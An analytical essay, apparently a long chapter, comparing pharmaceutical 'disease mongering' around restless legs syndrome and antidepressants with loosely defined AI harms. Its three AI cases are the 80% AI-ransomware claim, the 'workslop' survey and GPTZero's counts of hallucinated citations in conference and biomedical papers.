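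Supporters argue that advertising only the drug fails many of the people who need it. According to *Building Strong Condition Brands*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, people who don't recognise their symptoms are less likely to see a doctor, and family doctors have no time to ask about every possible condition. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Branding Disease* adds that a brand can make a condition seem less shameful. These are good reasons to expect campaigns to reach some people who need help, but the campaigns may also reach people who don't. An experiment with actors gives some idea of what happens when each group sees a doctor.

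### What doctors do when patients ask

For *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) sent actors posing as patients on 298 unannounced visits to 152 doctors in California and New York State. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they suspected an actor in only 13% of visits.

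Each actor played a patient with either major depression, a disabling illness for which antidepressants are an accepted treatment, or adjustment disorder, an excessive reaction to a stressful event such as a divorce. Kravitz said there was "no evidence" to support antidepressants for adjustment disorder, especially when the symptoms are mild and recent, and called prescribing them in the adjustment disorder cases the actors played "at the margin of clinical appropriateness".

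The researchers also randomly assigned what each actor would ask for, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005). Some asked for Paxil, an antidepressant made by GSK, and said they had seen a commercial for it. Others said a television programme about depression had got them thinking, and asked for medication without naming a brand. The rest asked for nothing. The table shows how often the doctors prescribed an antidepressant.

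| Actor's request | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |

Asking for a drug made a prescription much more likely for both conditions, and it also improved overall care for actors portraying major depression. Kravitz and colleagues defined minimally acceptable care as an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist, or a follow-up appointment within two weeks. Only 56% of these actors received it when they asked for nothing, compared with 90% when they asked for Paxil and 98% when they made a general request for medication. Doctors often undertreated serious depression unless the patient made a request.

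But for adjustment disorder, asking for Paxil raised the prescribing rate from 10% to 55%. Asking for medication also raised the rate at which doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for actors portraying the disorder, from 18% to 50%.

If 100 people with each condition asked for Paxil, they would get 67 more prescriptions than if they asked for nothing, with 22 going to people with major depression and 45 to people with adjustment disorder. If they made a general request instead, they would get 74 more, with 45 going to people with major depression and 29 to people with adjustment disorder. The general request, which followed a programme about the illness, therefore did more good and less harm than the request for Paxil, which followed a commercial for the drug. Each combination of condition and request had only about 50 visits, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

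GSK's Paxil also gained most where the case for treatment was weakest. Among actors who asked for Paxil and received a prescription, about 25% of those portraying major depression got Paxil or its generic equivalent, compared with about 60% of those portraying adjustment disorder.

A GSK spokeswoman told CBS News that the study was flawed because the company was advertising only Paxil CR, an extended-release version, at the time, so the actors were asking for a product that was not advertised on television. This matters little, because the experiment measured how doctors respond to a request. But the experiment can't show how many real patients ask for a drug because of an advertisement, or how ill those patients are. If most of them have major depression, advertising could do more good than harm.

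Critics of drug advertising also worried that patients' requests for drugs would distract doctors from a proper examination. The researchers could check this because the actors complained of wrist or back pain as well as low mood. A follow-up analysis, described in UCSF's *Patients' Requests for Antidepressants Can Influence Physician Evaluation of Depression* (2006), found no evidence that requests kept doctors from taking a full history or treating the pain.

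### The case for publicity

The claim that one in ten adults had restless legs syndrome was misleading, but the claim that doctors were missing it was largely true. Allen and colleagues identified 416 people with frequent and distressing symptoms. Of the 337 who had told a doctor about them, only 21 had received the correct diagnosis. In its defence to the British authority, GSK cited another large study of primary care patients, in which 65% of those with the syndrome had consulted a doctor about it and only 8–13% had received the diagnosis. GSK had an obvious interest in such figures, but even if the true diagnosis rate were several times higher than 6%, most of these patients would still have gone undiagnosed.

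Phelps, the self-described disease monger, points out that Moynihan, a critic, had a book to sell and a conference to fill. Everyone who writes about the boundaries of illness may have something to gain, including those who want to narrow them. That is a fair warning against judging an argument by who makes it, though a book about disease mongering is unlikely to cause physical side effects, as a drug can.

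A more fundamental objection is that experts may be the wrong people to draw the boundary between healthy and sick. Amaral (2006), in *Defining Disease in the Information Age*, observes that restless legs, depression and sexual problems all consist of symptoms that almost everyone has to some degree. Treatment is worthwhile only if the symptoms matter to the patient, who is the best judge of that. Amaral would have doctors explain the benefits and risks and let patients decide, without first classifying them as "normal" or "sick". Some healthy people will then choose treatment and some sick people will refuse it, and Amaral thinks both are probably entitled to do so. He makes exceptions for children, research and public spending, where somebody else has to draw a line.

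Amaral's proposal would remove much of the reason to argue about definitions, but it depends, as he recognises, on patients getting accurate information. He wants doctors to tell patients more because otherwise drug companies will. Readers of the 33 newspaper articles would have struggled to make an informed choice, because only one article gave a figure for how much ropinirole helped.

### Did genetics prove the critics wrong?

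In 2007 researchers at deCODE Genetics, an Icelandic company, reported a genetic variant linked to periodic limb movements in sleep, which most people with restless legs also have. They compared 306 people who had these movements with 15,664 Icelanders from the general population, then confirmed the link in two smaller groups, one of them American. According to MDedge's *Gene Sequence Variant Linked to Restless Legs Syndrome*, they presented the result as an answer to people who doubted that the syndrome was real. Carriers of the variant also tended to have lower iron stores, which fitted an existing theory about the cause. deCODE also had a commercial interest in the discovery. Bionity's *deCODE Gene Discovery Points to New Approach for Treating Major Sleep Disorder* reports that the company planned to look for drugs based on it.

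Later studies have put the genetic link beyond reasonable doubt. *Genome-wide Meta-analyses of Restless Legs Syndrome Yield Insights into Genetic Architecture* (Schormair, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared 116,647 people who have the syndrome with more than 1.5 million who don't, and raised the number of genetic regions known to affect the risk from 22 to 164.

Their results also show why the definition matters. They combined three groups of patients and estimated heritability in each, which here means the share of the differences in risk that common genetic variants explain. The estimate was 26% where expert clinicians had made the diagnosis, 17% where researchers had used a detailed questionnaire, and 14% where customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe had reported a diagnosis or treatment.

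Akçimen, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-specific and Multi-ancestry Genome-wide Association Studies of Restless Legs Syndrome*, note that most of the cases in the 2024 study came from a single self-report question. They re-examined the 193 genetic variants that study had identified and confirmed 45 in their own European data. None of the other 148 had reached the usual standard of significance among clinician-diagnosed patients. The best-known variant, near the gene MEIS1, multiplied the odds of having the syndrome by 3.71 among clinician-diagnosed patients, but by only about 1.8 to 2 in studies that pooled several groups.

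One explanation is that the looser definitions included people with some other problem, as Woloshin and Schwartz had suspected of the Kentucky survey. Another is that clinics see the most severe cases, in which genes may play a larger part. Either way, the genetic evidence shows that the syndrome is real, but not who is ill enough to need a drug. Similarly, proving that a new attack on AI systems works does not establish whether a company needs to buy protection.

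### Why doctors now avoid ropinirole

In 2012 the American Academy of Sleep Medicine recommended ropinirole and a similar drug, pramipexole, as standard treatments for restless legs. Its current guideline, published in January 2025, advises against the standard use of both. The academy's announcement, *New Guideline Provides Treatment Recommendations for Restless Legs Syndrome*, attributes this advice to augmentation, in which the drugs themselves gradually make the symptoms worse.

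In a patient with augmentation, symptoms that used to begin at bedtime may start in the afternoon, come on sooner after sitting down, or spread to the arms. Researchers don't fully understand why. *Sleep Related Movement Disorders*, a 2025 review, describes nerve cells becoming less responsive to dopamine as one likely contributor. Doctors often respond to worsening symptoms by raising the dose, which brings relief for a while and then makes the augmentation worse.

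Augmentation usually takes months or years to appear, so it did not show up in the short trials that led to FDA approval. John Winkelman, who chaired the group that wrote the new guideline, had helped run the research behind pramipexole's approval for restless legs. In *An RLS Prescription Revolution May Have Begun*, he told Arnett "I was naive" and said 12-week trials are too short for disorders that can last a lifetime. But there had been warnings. Researchers described augmentation in 1996 in patients taking levodopa, an older drug that also acts through dopamine. In 2004 Winkelman and a colleague reported that it was more common with pramipexole than earlier studies had suggested, but judged it "manageable".

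Augmentation turned out to be very common. ConsultantLive's *RLS Guidelines Advise Against Dopamine Agonists* puts the rate at 7–10% of patients a year. At a constant rate, 52–65% of patients would have developed it after ten years. Arnett gives 40–70% over ten years for ropinirole and pramipexole.

Doctors were still widely prescribing dopamine agonists for restless legs long after GSK's campaign. *High National Rates of High-dose Dopamine Agonist Prescribing for Restless Legs Syndrome* (Winkelman, 2021) examined American prescriptions from October 2017 to September 2018. About 59% of an estimated 670,000 patients diagnosed with restless legs were taking a dopamine agonist. About 19% of all the patients, or 128,000 people, had prescriptions for more than the recommended maximum dose.

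The academy now advises doctors to look first for things that make the symptoms worse, such as alcohol, caffeine, some antidepressants and untreated sleep apnoea, and to test the patient's iron levels and treat a shortage. If the patient still needs a drug, the guideline strongly recommends gabapentin, pregabalin or gabapentin enacarbil, which do not cause augmentation. A German guideline, *Restless Legs Syndrome*, also recommends starting with this type of drug, or else keeping the dose of any dopamine drug as low as possible.

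The new guideline also has ties to industry. Winkelman served on a steering committee for Luitpold Pharmaceuticals, which was studying an intravenous iron treatment that the guideline strongly recommends for patients with low iron. The academy's rules excluded people with the most serious conflicts of interest and required those with lesser conflicts to withdraw from related discussions.

The guideline's advice against ropinirole is conditional, meaning it suits most patients but not all. Patients who care more about quick relief than about the long-term risk can still choose the drug. William Ondo, a neurologist in Houston who treats many people with augmentation, told Arnett that the guideline was "too strongly worded". He still prescribes dopamine agonists to some patients when gabapentin fails or causes side effects. Many of them are elderly and so less likely to take the drugs long enough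 to develop augmentation. However, he takes about five patients off dopamine agonists for every one he starts on them.

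## Have AI harms been defined broadly in order to sell protection?

The claim that one in ten American adults had restless legs syndrome depended on a single loose survey question. Two widely reported figures about AI harms from 2025 also depended on loose definitions, and a company with something to sell helped produce each one. One was that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. The other was that 40% of American desk workers had received "workslop", or poor AI-generated work, in the previous month.

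### Did AI drive 80% of ransomware attacks?

Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files, then demand money to unlock them. In April 2025, two researchers from MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, completed a working paper on how these criminals use AI. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that use AI. The subtitle and summary contain a much stronger claim, that AI itself drove 80% of attacks.

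They reached the figure by listing eight groups that they believed used AI and counting every attack those groups made in 2024. They did not show that AI played a part in each attack, so the figure may include attacks made without AI by groups that used it for other work.

Their figures for 2024 cover ten groups.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as using AI? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | yes |
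| RansomHub | 548 | yes |
| Play | 340 | no |
| Akira | 314 | yes |
| Medusa | 199 | no |
| BlackBasta | 189 | yes |
| ALPHV | 155 | yes |
| Cactus | 93 | yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | yes |
| All ten | 2,811 | 2,272 |

Siegel and colleagues called 2,811 the total number of recorded ransomware events, but it is the number of attacks by these ten groups alone, so the 80% does not describe ransomware as a whole. They also headed their table of the ten groups "AI associated", yet counted the attacks by Play and Medusa as the 19% that did not involve AI.

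The result depends heavily on what counts as an AI attack.

| Rule for counting | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten "AI associated" groups count | 2,811 of 2,811 | 100% |
| Eight groups count (the published figure) | 2,272 of 2,811 | 81% |
| As published, but with LockBit left out of the data | 1,457 of 1,996 | 73% |
| As published, but with LockBit counted as not using AI | 1,457 of 2,811 | 52% |
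| Only FunkSec counts | 74 of 2,811 | 2.6% |

The paper's references are a reason to try the stricter rules. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, the paper cites an overview of each group from the US government's cybersecurity agency, and none of the titles mentions AI. For Akira, it cites a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the year in question. Only FunkSec has a reference whose title calls the group AI-powered, and that title, from the security company Check Point, includes the word "alleged". Siegel and colleagues also cited a Microsoft post and a public list of attackers who use AI, so they may have had other grounds for including some of the groups.

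The paper defines AI-powered ransomware just as broadly. The abilities it lists include changing the ransomware's own code to evade antivirus software, finding and disabling backups, and setting the ransom according to what the victim can afford. Criminals can do all of this with ordinary programs and some research. The paper even gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks", although both date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The medical equivalent would be redefining a disease to cover symptoms people have always had.

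### How the figure spread

The claim grew stronger as other people repeated it. MIT Sloan published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which reproduces reporting by The Register. Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025) wrote on a network of security blogs that criminals were adopting AI faster than the industry had predicted, and linked to the paper.

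TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI but gave no evidence, and that he knew this was untrue because he monitored many of the groups. He also objected that one of its examples, Emotet, had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security expert, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methodology.

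Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes a post in which Beaumont wrote that the companies that investigate break-ins keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. This is a good argument against the idea that AI has transformed the attacks, but it doesn't rule out smaller uses of AI. An investigator who finds a stolen password may not be able to tell whether a chatbot helped the thief.

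Critics also saw a conflict of interest. Techzine reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. Beaumont specified that this was a technical advisory board. The title page showed that two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, but MIT's name probably gave the figure more authority than the company's name alone would have.

MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and put up a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave the blog post a more neutral title. Siegel said an updated version was on its way. He said the paper's main points were that criminals are using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. No revised version seems to have appeared.

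The paper's data do not even support the claim that AI use was increasing. The same eight groups made 2,262 of 2,751 attacks in 2023, or 82%, slightly more than their share in 2024. The method could hardly have detected an increase, because it counts either all of a group's attacks as using AI or none of them.

### What ransomware groups do with AI

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl found little evidence that AI had changed how ransomware groups operate, though they did find groups using it. Leaked chats from BlackBasta, one of the eight groups in the MIT paper, show members discussing the use of ChatGPT to write phishing emails, fix code and check stolen email addresses. Another group, FulcrumSec, used a language model to search stolen data for anything that would pressure the victim during negotiations.

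Lyne and MacColl think criminals have been slow to automate their attacks because they have little need to. So many organisations have weak security that a shortage of victims does not limit a gang's income. When the group Cl0p stole data from more than a thousand victims at once, it seems to have struggled to deal with them all. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter more in helping gangs exploit data they have already stolen.

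BlackBasta did use AI, but its members used it as a chatbot for office work. If that makes every attack by a group an AI attack, the true share of AI attacks could be very high, and it will approach 100% as chatbots become ordinary office software. If the term covers only attacks in which AI picks the target and carries out the break-in, the share was probably tiny. Even in JADEPUFFER, a recent case that people described as ransomware run by AI agents, a human chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage.

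Neither Beaumont nor Lyne and MacColl give a percentage, and no company that investigates attacks seems to have published one for 2025 or 2026. AI models have become much better at hacking since the paper came out, but that doesn't make its count of attacks in 2024 correct.

### Workslop

In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" in Harvard Business Review. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* quotes their definition, which is AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. A typical example is a long, polished report that leaves a colleague to work out what it means and what is missing.

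BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted sometimes sending it.

The survey question was broader than the definition. Its wording, reproduced in Collins (2025), *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, covered work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that looked complete but was unhelpful, poor, "and/or" apparently the result of too little effort by the sender. According to the question, the work might also have been too long, hard to read, "fancy", or different in tone from normal. Because of the "and/or", a useful email could count if the sender seemed to have put in too little effort.

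Respondents also had to guess whether AI was involved. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) notes that some people who know AI writing well can reliably recognise it, but that readers can also see human writing as slop. So the 40% includes an unknown number of people who received bad work that a colleague wrote without AI.

BetterUp's 40% figure includes anyone who noticed a single poor document. The company could have led with a stricter number, such as the share of workers who lost several hours a month, though no definition would have removed this problem completely. Kommers et al. (2026) argue in *Why Slop Matters* that slop has no sharp boundary and that its examples only resemble one another, for instance by looking competent on the surface and taking almost no effort to make.

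The wording of the questions about sending workslop seems to have mattered even more. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reports that only 18% of people who used AI at work admitted to sending AI content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. BetterUp's 53% figure includes everyone who said at least some of the work they sent might be workslop.

Some coverage overstated the survey's findings. UNLEASH's *40% of AI-generated content is 'workslop'* (2025) reported the share of workers who had received any workslop as the share of AI content that is workslop, which the survey did not measure.

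### How BetterUp reached $9 million

BetterUp estimated that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people more than $9 million a year. The researchers asked respondents how long they spent dealing with it and used their reported salaries to convert that time into money, which came to $186 a month for each affected worker. They then multiplied this by the share of workers affected, which was 41% before rounding, according to ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions*.

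10,000 workers × 41% × $186 × 12 months = $9.15 million

BetterUp sometimes describes the $186 as the cost of a single incident, which can't be right for a typical worker. Respondents spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each incident, so it would cost $186 only if they earned about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year. *Workslop*, a preprint with very similar results, puts the time lost at 3.4 hours a month. At $186 for that time, the implied salary is a more believable $114,000 or so, so the $186 probably covers more than one incident.

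A bigger problem is that the estimate counts all the time people spent on workslop, including time they would have spent on the same work anyway. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* puts the average at one hour and 51 minutes per incident, only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist, gave Jacobs the same comparison. If that comparison is right, AI caused about 18% of the cost, or $1.65 million of the $9.15 million.

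Even that leaves out the time the sender saved. If AI saved the sender an hour and the recipient spent an extra 20 minutes, the company gained 40 minutes, though the recipient has good reason to be annoyed.

BetterUp calls the $9 million figure "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships, staff turnover and lost trust. These costs may well be real, since about half of the recipients thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability, and about a third were less willing to work with that person again. But BetterUp did not put a price on any of these costs, so it can't say whether the true total is above or below $9 million.

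### Coaching as the remedy

BetterUp blames workslop mainly on how organisations manage people. It says that trust within a team "reduces workslop by 61%", and that employees who feel confident and in control of AI are half as likely to send poor AI work. It adds that neither of these "comes from a better AI tool", and that helping leaders with such problems is "what BetterUp is built for". On its demonstration page, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, the company says, "Coaching builds the mindsets that beat workslop."

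The word "reduces" is too strong for a survey result. A survey can show that trusting teams report less workslop, but not that trust is the cause. People may trust their colleagues more when those colleagues send them good work.

BetterUp's chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that workslop is "not a limitation of the tool" but of the human using it. He may be right, since a careful person can turn a poor AI draft into good work. That explanation also suits BetterUp's business, which is coaching people. But some of the company's advice costs nothing. Liebscher told Jacobs that the most important thing people can do is review AI output before sharing it.

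### What can a survey of annoyed workers show?

The survey is decent evidence that many office workers receive work they consider bad, blame AI for it, and resent the people who send it. The recipients are the best people to report their own annoyance, but they can't tell us whether AI has made work worse overall.

Collins points out that people produced plenty of bad work before AI, and that those who now send AI slop might have sent something just as poor without AI. He also objects that the researchers asked about bad AI work but not about good AI work or time saved. A survey that also asked about those might have found a net benefit. About 10% of respondents said they saw a colleague as more creative, capable or trustworthy after receiving workslop from them, which Collins takes as a sign that some respondents answered carelessly.

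The best argument for the term "workslop" is that AI has shifted work from the sender to the recipient, and having a name for this makes it easier to complain about. Before chatbots, writing a long report usually took longer than reading it, which discouraged people from sending useless ones. Now someone can produce a report in a minute and leave a colleague to spend an hour on it. Information Age quotes the researchers as saying that workslop "uniquely uses machines to offload cognitive work to another human being".

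People who did not coin the word "workslop" have also reported carelessness with AI. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report that their global research found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They also mention that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised for an A$440,000 report to the Australian government that contained multiple AI-generated errors. Neither piece of evidence shows how common workslop is, but both suggest that BetterUp was describing something real.

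### Later measurements

The preprint *Workslop* surveyed 962 American desk workers and found that 38% had received workslop and 52.7% had sent it. These results shouldn't count as independent confirmation of BetterUp's, because the two sets are so close that they may come from the same project.

Other companies soon ran their own surveys. In January 2026 Zapier, which sells workplace automation software, published a survey of more than 1,100 American AI users. According to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026), the average worker spent more than half a working day each week fixing AI output. That is about five times the 3.4 hours a month in the preprint. The two surveys questioned different kinds of worker and counted different things. The preprint covered poor work that colleagues had sent, whereas Zapier included any time people spent revising or redoing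 AI output.

By that standard almost everyone has the problem. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that only 2% of respondents to Zapier's survey did not need to revise AI output. Yet revising a first draft is a normal part of writing, and 92% of the same respondents said AI made them more productive. HR Dive describes a survey of 6,000 workers in which Glean, which sells AI software to companies, used another new word, "botsitting".

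BetterUp has also reported large benefits from AI. In its more recent survey of leaders, 84% said AI saved them time, with an average saving of 6.5 hours a week. Leaders are not typical workers, and people may be as bad at estimating time saved as time lost. But if we accept BetterUp's self-reported figure for time lost, it is hard to see why we should ignore its figure for time saved.

Experiments are a better way to find out what AI does to work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers for six months. Workers who received the tool spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer. The experiment did not measure workslop, and the people who saved time may have been sending worse emails. Researchers could also ask judges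 to rate the emails and reports without knowing who had the tool, and time how long colleagues spend on them. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

### How closely do the two cases fit the pattern?

Both harms had broad definitions, but there is only circumstantial evidence that anyone broadened them to sell something. The table compares each case with the five steps of disease mongering.

| Step | AI-driven ransomware | Workslop |
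|---|---|---|
| Draw the boundary wide | Documented: the count includes every attack by eight groups | Documented: the survey question is broader than the definition |
| Name the condition | Weak: Check Point was already writing about "AI-powered ransomware" | Documented: BetterUp and Stanford coined the word |
| Publicise it as common and missed | Documented for common, weaker for missed | Documented: BetterUp calls it a "hidden tax" on productivity |
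| Recruit experts | Documented funding and board ties, but the motive is inferred | Documented partnership with Stanford, but the motive is inferred |
| Sell the treatment | Mostly inferred | Documented: BetterUp offers coaching alongside the survey results |

The link to a sale is weak in the ransomware case. Siegel and colleagues recommended many kinds of defence, including some that Safe Security does not appear to sell, and warned that AI security tools alone would not be enough. For one recommendation, software that uses AI to estimate risk, they cited a post on Safe Security's blog about its product, one of more than 70 references. Safe Security had an obvious interest in frightening potential customers, but there is no public evidence of how much it used the figure in its sales or whether doing so won it any business.

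Workslop is a closer match. BetterUp helped invent the name, ran the survey, calculated the cost and offered the remedy. Its researchers described the confusion and frustration of opening a bad document, then invited readers to diagnose themselves: "If this sounds familiar, you have been workslopped." In its poster about restless legs, GSK also started from a common experience, but it told people to ask a doctor, who might have said that nothing was wrong.

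Both definitions have innocent explanations. Jeffrey Hancock, who directs the Stanford lab, told Axios that the researchers had noticed workslop in their own lives and heard complaints from friends and family. Security specialists may overestimate the importance of their own subject, as medical specialists do. Academics benefit from a striking result whether or not a company sells anything. To show that the definitions began as a way to sell products, we would need something like the marketing plan for irritable bowel syndrome that Moynihan found, and nobody has published one for either case.

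## Can a harm named by a seller turn out to be real?

Nobody has independently confirmed the headline figures for AI-driven ransomware or workslop, but another harm that a seller publicised under a new name has held up much better. GPTZero, a Canadian company best known for detecting AI-written text, also sells Hallucination Check, which looks for references to publications that don't exist. Chatbots can produce these because they generate plausible text without necessarily looking anything up. In January 2026, GPTZero announced that it had found 100 such references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It called the practice "vibe citing".

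### What GPTZero found

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and that its staff confirmed the 100 hallucinated citations by hand. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. The higher figure is about 1.1% of the scanned papers. One paper contained 13 of the 100 citations.

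They define a vibe citation as one that "likely resulted from the use of generative AI". They look for errors that chatbots often make and people rarely do:

- blending or paraphrasing the details of real sources
- inventing an author, title, link or journal
- changing the authors or title of a real source, for instance by guessing a first name from an initial or leaving an author out

The definition excludes misspellings, dead links and other mistakes a person could plausibly make. People also leave out authors, and Shmatko and colleagues' own example of an ordinary "flawed" citation has an author missing, so it is unclear whether the definition covers that error.

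Many of the 100 citations are clearly fake. One lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Another credits John Smith and Jane Doe with an article that the cited journal never published. Three have identification numbers ending in "XXXX".

Others are closer to careless referencing. One is for a real paper, MuSR, but omits two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it, and names the wrong conference. Another combines the title of one well-known paper with a different paper's authors, date and conference, a mistake a person could make by copying the wrong line. In a third case, the researchers who included the citation explained that they had made a mistake in generating it and supplied the work they had meant to cite. GPTZero added their correction below its table.

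Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by type. Sixty-six were complete inventions, 27 mixed real and false details, and seven had other faults, such as unfilled placeholders. Ansari relied on GPTZero's notes, so this isn't an independent check, but it gives a rough idea of how much the total depends on the definition. Counting only complete inventions would cut GPTZero's total by about a third. A strict definition cut the popular figure for restless legs syndrome by much more.

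### The sales pitch and the conferences' response

GPTZero was open about its commercial interest. Its report warned of a "tsunami of AI slop" and ended with a section headed "Surf the Tsunami with Hallucination Check". It also linked to an earlier investigation of Deloitte's report for the Australian government and claimed that GPTZero's tool would have saved about $5,000 per citation. That figure seems to be Deloitte's refund of A$98,000 divided by the 19 citations that GPTZero considered hallucinated, which attributes the whole refund to those citations even though the report had other problems.

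In late 2025, GPTZero checked 300 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading AI conference, and found at least one obvious fake citation in 50 of them, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, then told Fortune that ICLR had already hired the company to check future submissions (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

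In its account of that year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) describes using an automated system to look for fake references, though it does not name GPTZero. Because the system also flagged many real references, at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and let authors appeal.

ICLR's figures suggest that the 300 papers in GPTZero's first scan were not typical. If one in six of all 19,525 submissions had contained a fake reference, about 3,250 papers would have been affected. ICLR rejected only 779 papers without full review, for rule violations of every kind. Authors withdrew another 5,042, some of which may have had fake references. GPTZero itself had predicted that it would find only hundreds.

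The NeurIPS board did not dispute the findings, but it questioned how much they mattered. It told Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have read a real paper, described it to a chatbot, and asked for a formatted reference. The board had an interest in defending papers it had accepted, but it had a point, because a fake reference in the introduction doesn't change the result of an experiment.

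Medical editors also disagree about how serious the problem is. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, would first ask whether the paper's results depend on that reference.

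### Counting by hand

Researchers with no citation checker to sell soon published their own counts. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) offers the closest comparison with NeurIPS and covers all 17,842 papers from six language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Its data date from early January 2026, before GPTZero published its NeurIPS report.

They extracted about 740,000 references and picked out those that appeared to cite a paper from their own field or from a large preprint archive. A program then searched several databases for each title. If it found no close match, the researchers looked for the work themselves. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they couldn't find the work, or if at least two important details, such as the authors and the conference, were wrong.

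The program flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of them. How often they confirmed one depended on how many suspicious references a paper had.

| Suspicious references in the paper | Papers flagged | Papers confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |
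| All | 2,950 | 295 | 10% |

The confirmed figure was one paper in 60. One in six had been flagged, and a company that wanted to cause alarm could have announced that all of those were suspect. The confirmed share rose from 0.28% (20 papers) in 2024 to 2.59% (275 papers) in 2025. At the last of the six conferences, 3.7% of papers were affected, more than three times GPTZero's figure for NeurIPS. The conferences and methods differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that GPTZero undercounted, but it gives no sign that the company exaggerated.

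### An audit of medical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told CBS News that he became interested in fake citations after an AI app put one into one of his own papers. He and his colleagues published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. When a reference came with an identifier, they checked whether the record it pointed to matched the title in the reference. If it didn't, they searched four databases for the title and called the reference fabricated if none had it.

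They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fake reference. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and in the first weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fake.

The audit has weaknesses. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods", which relied on AI. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. The audit also couldn't show why a reference was fake. Chatbots are an obvious possible cause, but paper mills, businesses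 that sell fraudulent papers, may also have become more active.

### Why a baseline from before chatbots helps

Some references were impossible to find long before ChatGPT, because authors misspelt titles, databases missed obscure journals, and software misread the text. A checker that treats every untraceable reference as an AI invention will therefore include many ordinary errors in its count.

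Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared references from before and after chatbots became popular. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives, going back to 2020, and searched for each title in large databases and finally in Google Scholar. The share they couldn't match stayed fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then began to rise, most steeply from mid-2024. They treated the earlier rate as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

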